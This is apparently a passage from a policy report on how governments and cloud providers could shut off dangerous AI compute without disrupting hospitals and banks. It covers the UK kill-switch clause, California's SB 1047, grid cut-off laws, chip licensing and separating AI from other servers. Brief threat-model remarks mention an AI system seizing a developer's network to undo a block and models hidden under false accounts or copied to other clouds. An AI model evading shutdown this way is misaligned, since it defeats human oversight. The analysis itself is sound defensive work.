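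The **Israeli military unit** was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

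Microsoft could be so selective because the ministry had divided its work among several subscriptions. A bank could likewise keep its AI agents in one account and its payment software in another. A provider could then suspend the agents without disrupting payments, unless the payment software relied on the agents' answers.

The review was also slow, partly because Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' data, so its investigators had to rely on the company's own records, such as bills and internal messages. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report, and reportedly planned to put them on AWS. Microsoft disabled the services too late to stop much of the activity that had prompted the decision. An AI developer with a few days' warning could likewise copy a model to another cloud, if it could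 find enough chips there.

In all three cases the provider kept its servers and accelerators, and could rent them to another customer after the suspension, perhaps another AI developer. Suspending an account stops that customer's computation but doesn't reduce the amount of AI the cloud can run.

### When the same methods would fail

**Each provider knew what to switch off.** Lutnick named two models, and each suspension applied to a known customer. A provider without that knowledge might have to cut off many models or accounts at once. A hidden copy of a model could run under a different name or in an account opened with false details.

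Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are even harder to withdraw. Bedrock could stop offering one, but customers could keep running their own copies on rented accelerators, on another cloud or in their own buildings. Anthropic had not released Fable 5's files, so a few companies controlled every authorised copy.

The providers also cooperated. Anthropic had reportedly refused an informal request but obeyed a formal order within hours, and AWS, Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to follow Anthropic's instructions. A developer might have ignored the order if it were outside American jurisdiction or believed it was close to a decisive lead over its rivals. Even a willing developer could fail if an AI system had gained enough control of the developer's network to undo the block.

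**Finally, the software that carried out the cuts was working.** On 12 June, engineers could log in, change the list of available models and send the change to every region. During the AWS outage of October 2025, operators might have been unable to stop some servers with ordinary commands for several hours. If the control software failed in that way, or if engineers could no longer trust it, they would have to use network switches and breakers, which cut off equipment regardless of whether it is running Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

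## Laws and proposals for shutting off AI compute

The US government used an export rule to get Fable 5 withdrawn, though the rule was not designed for emergency shutdowns. Lawmakers in Britain and California have drafted measures for that purpose. American grid authorities have also claimed or sought the power to cut electricity to large data centres when supplies run short. For a bank or hospital on a shared cloud, the important details are what an official could order shut off and whether anyone must first consider the other tenants.

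| Measure | What it could shut off | Protection for other tenants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British new clause 12 | A data centre, or an AI system it makes available | None stated | Left out of the Bill by the Commons |
| House of Lords version | A data centre, or any widely used AI system | None stated | Opposed by the government |
| California SB 1047, duty on developers | The developer's own model and its training | Developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |
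| California SB 1047, duty on computing clusters | One customer's AI resources | Shutdown limited to that customer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Texas SB 6 | A large site's grid supply | Exemptions for some industrial and gas sites | Law since 2025 |
| PJM's plan | A large site's grid supply | None for tenants | Adopted by PJM's board in January 2026 |

### The British amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's rules on the security of important computer systems and applies them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12, which would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of "data centres" or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". His 11 co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and an independent, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026).

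The minister could have used these powers only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. The security or operation of an important computer system had been compromised.
2. An AI system that a data centre made available had caused the problem or contributed to it.
3. The problem was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

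The clause therefore covered shutting off either a building or a model, but it had no rule for choosing between them. Shutting off a shared building could itself cause large-scale disruption of essential services, one of the harms the clause was meant to prevent. The clause did not require the minister to weigh that disruption against the harm from the AI, or to try shutting off only the model first. A court could perhaps have overturned an unreasonable order, but probably only after a hospital had lost the servers it ran in the building.

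The clause also might not have covered unreleased models, because it counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it was available to operators of essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. If a developer had been testing an unreleased model inside its own company and the model had broken into a hospital's network, the minister might have had no power to shut down even the building where the model was running.

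Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure communication channel for the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. These duties could have protected other tenants, depending on the regulations. If the regulations had required a separate breaker for each row of accelerators, an exercise could have tested whether a bank's software kept running when those breakers opened, which the power trials in Phoenix and London did not measure. But the clause would also have allowed regulations that required only one main switch per building.

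The rules on restarting posed a further risk to tenants. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming operations. The clause had no separate rule for restarting part of a site, so a hospital's servers might have stayed off while investigators studied an AI system in another hall.

Parliament would have received a report within seven days of an order. If officials had closed a site or turned off systems themselves, they would have had to tell the operator about its right to apply to the High Court. The court could have changed or cancelled the requirements or awarded compensation. A bank renting space at the site would have had no right to notice under the clause and no express right to apply to the court.

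### The supporters' case

Sobel drafted the clause with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his argument that AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". According to Hansard, he argued in the Commons on 16 June that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them. He also said that AI data centres are only one of four types, but his clause applied to every data centre regulated by the Bill.

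If the danger is as great as Sobel believes, a minister could justify shutting off a shared building even without being sure that the threat was real. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the shutdown, and that the shutdown would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The expected benefit exceeds the harm once the probability of a catastrophe is above 0.2%:

1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5) = 0.002

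Now suppose engineers could shut off only the AI, reducing the harm to everyone else by 90%. The threshold would fall to 0.02%, or to 0.04% if this narrower cut were only half as likely to work. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of an emergency power should want it to be selective. A minister who expects to close hospitals along with the AI will probably wait for stronger evidence, and may then act too late.

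### The Lords version

The Commons sent the Bill to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. By August, two peers, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, had proposed a revised version, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised clause would let a minister shut down any AI system "deployed on a substantial scale", whether or not it ran in a British data centre. On paper, that includes a model that runs on servers in Virginia and is used by British customers.

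The revised clause would also require companies that deploy such systems, including developers like Anthropic, to prepare for an order and rehearse carrying it out, as data-centre operators would. This would make it more practical to shut down a model alone, because the developer can often block it without shutting down the data centre. A company or person that neglected these duties would commit an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

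The peers partly closed the gap for unreleased models by extending the definition of an emergency to any AI system "operating from data centres". But a minister still could not order the shutdown of an AI system alone unless it was widely deployed. If an unreleased model was dangerous, the minister could only shut down the data centre, which would do more harm to other tenants.

Another of Kidron's amendments could help those tenants, although it does not mention shutdowns. The Bill regulates data centres above certain sizes, measured in megawatts. Kidron proposed that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could also include a smaller one if an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have to consider the data centre's customers and its connections with essential services, so it would need to find out who the customers were. Neither the financial registers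 nor the public records of AI sites list each building's customers. A minister with access to Ofcom's findings would have a better idea of which buildings could be switched off safely.

### The government's rejection

Peers called a "kill switch" for powerful AI systems a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access to a model would do little to protect Britain, because superintelligent systems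 built in the United States would still overwhelm it.

This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to prevent a global catastrophe. It is weaker against the more limited power that Sobel proposed, since his clause applied when an AI system in a British data centre was contributing to an attack on important computer systems. Shutting down that system could stop its part in the attack, but someone could restart the attack from a copy abroad, so the benefit might last only hours or days. Whether that benefit justified the disruption would depend partly on how many other services went down with the AI.

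Another criticism was that a kill switch would solve only half of Britain's security problem, because the country would still rely on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In the June debate, the MP Chi Onwurah cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British plans for digital services. A British kill switch would not prevent such disruption, and could not turn a model back on after Washington had ordered it off.

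Attackers could also target an off-switch. The MP who chairs the joint committee on national security told the Commons that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have let someone disable their public transport. With a remote switch for data centres, an attacker who could forge a minister's order might similarly shut down hospitals and banks without breaking into either. The secure channel in Sobel's clause would reduce this risk, and a switch connected only to accelerators would limit the damage if the channel failed.

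### What the government did next

On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

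Inspection could make a later shutdown more selective, for example by establishing which sites run a model and how its developer would withdraw it. But a month after the amendment, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of AI among ten critical gaps. Chris Bloore, a member of the committee, had co-sponsored Sobel's clause. The committee also noted that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models.

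Part 4 of the Bill gives ministers a more general power to direct regulated companies in the interests of national security. A minister might try to use it to stop AI work at a data centre. But this power would not include the duties in Sobel's clause to install equipment and hold exercises, so the operator might receive the order without a tested way to keep serving its other customers.

*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee criticised the Bill in November for falling short of the security standards the country needs. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called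 on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but this international principle does not give British officials a way to switch anything off.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to enacting a selective shut-off law in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would initially have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train.

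Before training such a model, its developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that were under the developer's control. Wiener had narrowed the requirement after critics objected that a developer could not recall a model whose files anyone could download. The change made it possible for developers to comply, but the requirement would not have covered copies downloaded by others.

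The bill would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Neither version of the British clause contains such a duty. The bill's duty would have covered hospitals that used the model as well as those that only shared equipment with it. However, the bill did not explain how to weigh a hospital's loss against the danger from the model, and developers often know little about their customers' customers.

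SB 1047 also applied to companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have needed to be able to shut down all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models. The duty did not extend to other customers' resources. The customer's own payroll database could also have stayed on if the operator could tell which machines were running AI.

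That last condition might have been difficult to meet. A cloud provider knows which customer has rented a machine but may not know what the customer is running on it. The provider could shut off every accelerator in the customer's account. That would stop a large training run almost as effectively as a targeted shutdown, but it could also stop a small fraud-detection model that used the same type of chip. The bill required the operator to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, which would have helped identify the right account in advance.

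Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, and could give the public a false sense of security. This objection was unrelated to shared infrastructure. In 2025, California passed a narrower AI safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no full-shutdown requirement.

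### Grid laws

Texas already requires a physical means of cutting off large data centres. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, is a response to rapid growth in electricity demand, not to concerns about AI safety. It applies to sites that draw at least 75 MW, a small fraction of the load at the largest AI campuses. For sites connected after 2025, the local utility must have a procedure and equipment to reduce the site's supply when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts.

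The law exempts some gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers". Texas's utility rules define the latter as industrial customers for whom a power cut would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on their own premises. A chemical plant might qualify, but a data centre that holds the records of a hospital 300 km away probably would not, because the danger would arise at the hospital. The exemption therefore does not cover harm that a power cut causes elsewhere through a computer network.

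A cut under SB 6 might not stop the AI either. The law allows the grid operator to have large sites switch to backup generators instead of using less electricity. The servers that the owner had connected to the generators would then keep running, and SB 6 does not regulate which servers those are.

Texas officials also could not use the law against a dangerous model, since it applies only to electricity emergencies. A separate law could let an authorised official use the same equipment in an AI emergency. The state would then not have to install a new switch at every site, but it would still need a way to stop the generators.

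PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern US, has considered a similar arrangement. It normally pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and electricity customers cover the cost. In August 2025 it proposed that some new large sites connect without this reserved capacity. They would not pay for it, but PJM could cut them off before other customers in a shortage. Data-centre companies objected to being forced into a less reliable service, and PJM dropped the compulsory version. In January 2026 its board adopted a plan under which large new customers either bring their own generation or accept being cut off earlier in a shortage.

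Like SB 6, the plan treats a site as a single customer. It could still encourage companies to separate AI from essential services. Training can usually wait a few hours, so an AI developer might accept occasional power cuts in exchange for a faster grid connection. A hospital could accept them only with reliable backup power. Cloud companies would therefore have a reason to put training on sites with interruptible power and keep hospital records on sites with a guaranteed supply. They would do this to save time and money, but it would also make a later AI shut-off less harmful.

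### Unplugging the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart study how countries could check that others were keeping a deal to limit AI. One option is to unplug a data centre. They point out that this would harm other users if the site also did important work unrelated to AI, and recommend avoiding such co-location. They also describe the narrower option of unplugging only the AI chips.

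Unplugging chips is easier to verify than blocking a model in software, because an inspector can see that a cable is disconnected. The operator also cannot secretly reconnect thousands of cables at once. But unplugging is slow manual work, so it is a poor response to an emergency that unfolds in minutes. At a site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72, or about 1,400 racks, twenty pairs of workers would take nearly 12 hours if each pair needed ten minutes to disconnect a rack safely. Engineers could open the breakers first, which takes seconds, and then unplug the racks to keep anyone from turning them back on.

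In a mixed hall, somebody would also need an accurate list of which racks to unplug. Accelerator racks are usually easy to recognise by their dense equipment and liquid cooling, but a server with only one or two accelerators may look like its neighbours. Leaving a few such servers running would matter little if the aim was to stop a large training run, but more if it was to stop every copy of a small but dangerous model.

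### The cost of separate sites

A rule against housing AI and other computing in the same building would make the physical part of a shut-off much simpler, since officials could cut power to an AI building without checking what else was running there. But companies combine them partly to save money. Google estimated that separating urgent from less urgent work would require 20–30% more machines. That figure probably overstates the cost of separating AI, because accelerators and general servers are already different machines. Companies would mainly lose the ability to share power equipment and staff, and to fill empty floor space with whatever is in demand.

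Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including about $12 billion for things other than servers and networks. If separation raised that $12 billion by 10%, the total would rise by $1.2 billion, or about 3%. The 10% is only illustrative, and the cost could be much higher for an existing building, where a company would have to move equipment and interrupt customers. Applying a rule only to new buildings would avoid most of that expense, but old shared sites would remain for years.

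Instead of using separate buildings, a company could keep accelerators in their own hall, or in rows with their own breakers and cooling. This would keep some of the savings from sharing a building and still let engineers cut power to the AI alone. However, it would protect other services less than separate buildings would if a fire crew or utility could only cut off the whole building.

Physically separating AI servers from other servers does not separate the software that runs them. If an AI building and a bank's servers use the same login system, an engineer who disables that system to contain the AI will also lock out the bank. To separate the control planes too, a company could copy AWS's partitions, which have their own identity systems. That would be less convenient for customers, who often want an AI model to read data they already keep in the ordinary cloud.

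### Distance from users

Providers also want inference close to the people and software that use it, though distance adds little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so each 100 km between the user and the model adds about 1 millisecond to the round trip. A chatbot takes far longer than that to write an answer. Even a bank that needs a fraud score before it approves a payment could usually tolerate a model 100 km away.

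Fast inference is therefore a reason to keep the AI in the same part of the country, but it can still be in a different building. Laws that require data to stay within a country are a greater obstacle in small countries, which may have few suitable sites. A provider there might have to choose between a shared building and no local AI service.

Large training jobs have less need to be near users, but developers can spread them over several sites, so switching off one site may not stop the job for long. Keeping AI compute separate from essential services helps because officials could shut down all the sites at once without checking whether hospitals rely on any of them. Separation does not help if the developer has hidden part of the job in ordinary data centres or moved it abroad.

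### A halt across many countries

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, sets out what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. They would have to know where advanced chips are, monitor their use and control the production of new ones. The paper recommends moving chips into a limited number of registered data centres that inspectors can visit. Governments would also need to stop model files from spreading and track research that could make dangerous AI possible with fewer chips.

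Several of these measures would also protect other tenants. Officials could use a register of chips to identify which racks or buildings to cut power to. Moving the chips to registered sites would separate many of them from the systems that hospitals and banks use, but only if those sites excluded other work. If governments registered today's cloud buildings instead, they could locate the AI but still couldn't cut its power without harming other tenants.

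In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries jointly restrict dangerous AI development and deployment. They distinguish building the Off Switch from using it. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is now could still build it as insurance and decide later when to use it.

The proposal addresses the British government's concern about models abroad more completely than a national kill switch does, because it includes the countries where companies develop those models. It is also far harder to achieve. The United States and China would each have to trust that the other was complying, and each might fear that the other would use a pause to get ahead. Other countries could gain by hosting chips outside the agreement. These problems make an early agreement unlikely, but countries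 could start on the domestic parts, such as chip registers and separate breakers, without waiting for one.

### Licences for chips

A government could also make the chips themselves stop. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) describes chips that work only while they have a valid licence from a regulator. The regulator uses a secret cryptographic key to sign each licence for a particular chip. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and counts how much of the licence the chip has used. When the licence is used up, the chip stops working until it gets another.

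To shut off AI, the regulator would stop issuing licences. The general processors in the same building would keep running because they would not need a licence. The method would also work on chips whose location the regulator did not know. Petrie argues that some existing chips, such as Nvidia's H100, might support it through a software update, although someone with physical access and expensive equipment could still defeat the protection.

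If each chip's licence covered 30 days of full use, a dangerous model could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop it. One-day licences would make the shut-off much faster, but if the regulator's own systems failed for more than a day, every licensed chip could stop, including those that check payments for fraud. The licences could then cause AI and essential services to fail together, which they were meant to prevent.

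Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. This is a serious concern for a switch that can be triggered remotely. It applies less to Petrie's design, in which the chip needs no connection to the regulator and stops only if its licence is not renewed. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep chips running without permission, but could not turn them off with the key alone.

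### Essential services that need the AI

Even perfect separation would not help a hospital that relies on a model that the government shuts off. The government could exempt such users, for example by continuing to license the chips that serve them. But a chip licence doesn't control which model the chip runs, so someone could run the dangerous model on an exempt cluster. The exemption would be safer if inspectors could check the software, or if the hospital could use an older model not involved in the emergency.

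A standing list of exempt organisations would avoid a delay like the two-week wait for Mythos 5. The government could require each organisation on the list to name the models it uses, the sites that run them and the work that would stop without them. In doing so, some organisations might find that they could manage for a few weeks with an older model or a set of fixed rules, and no longer need the exemption.
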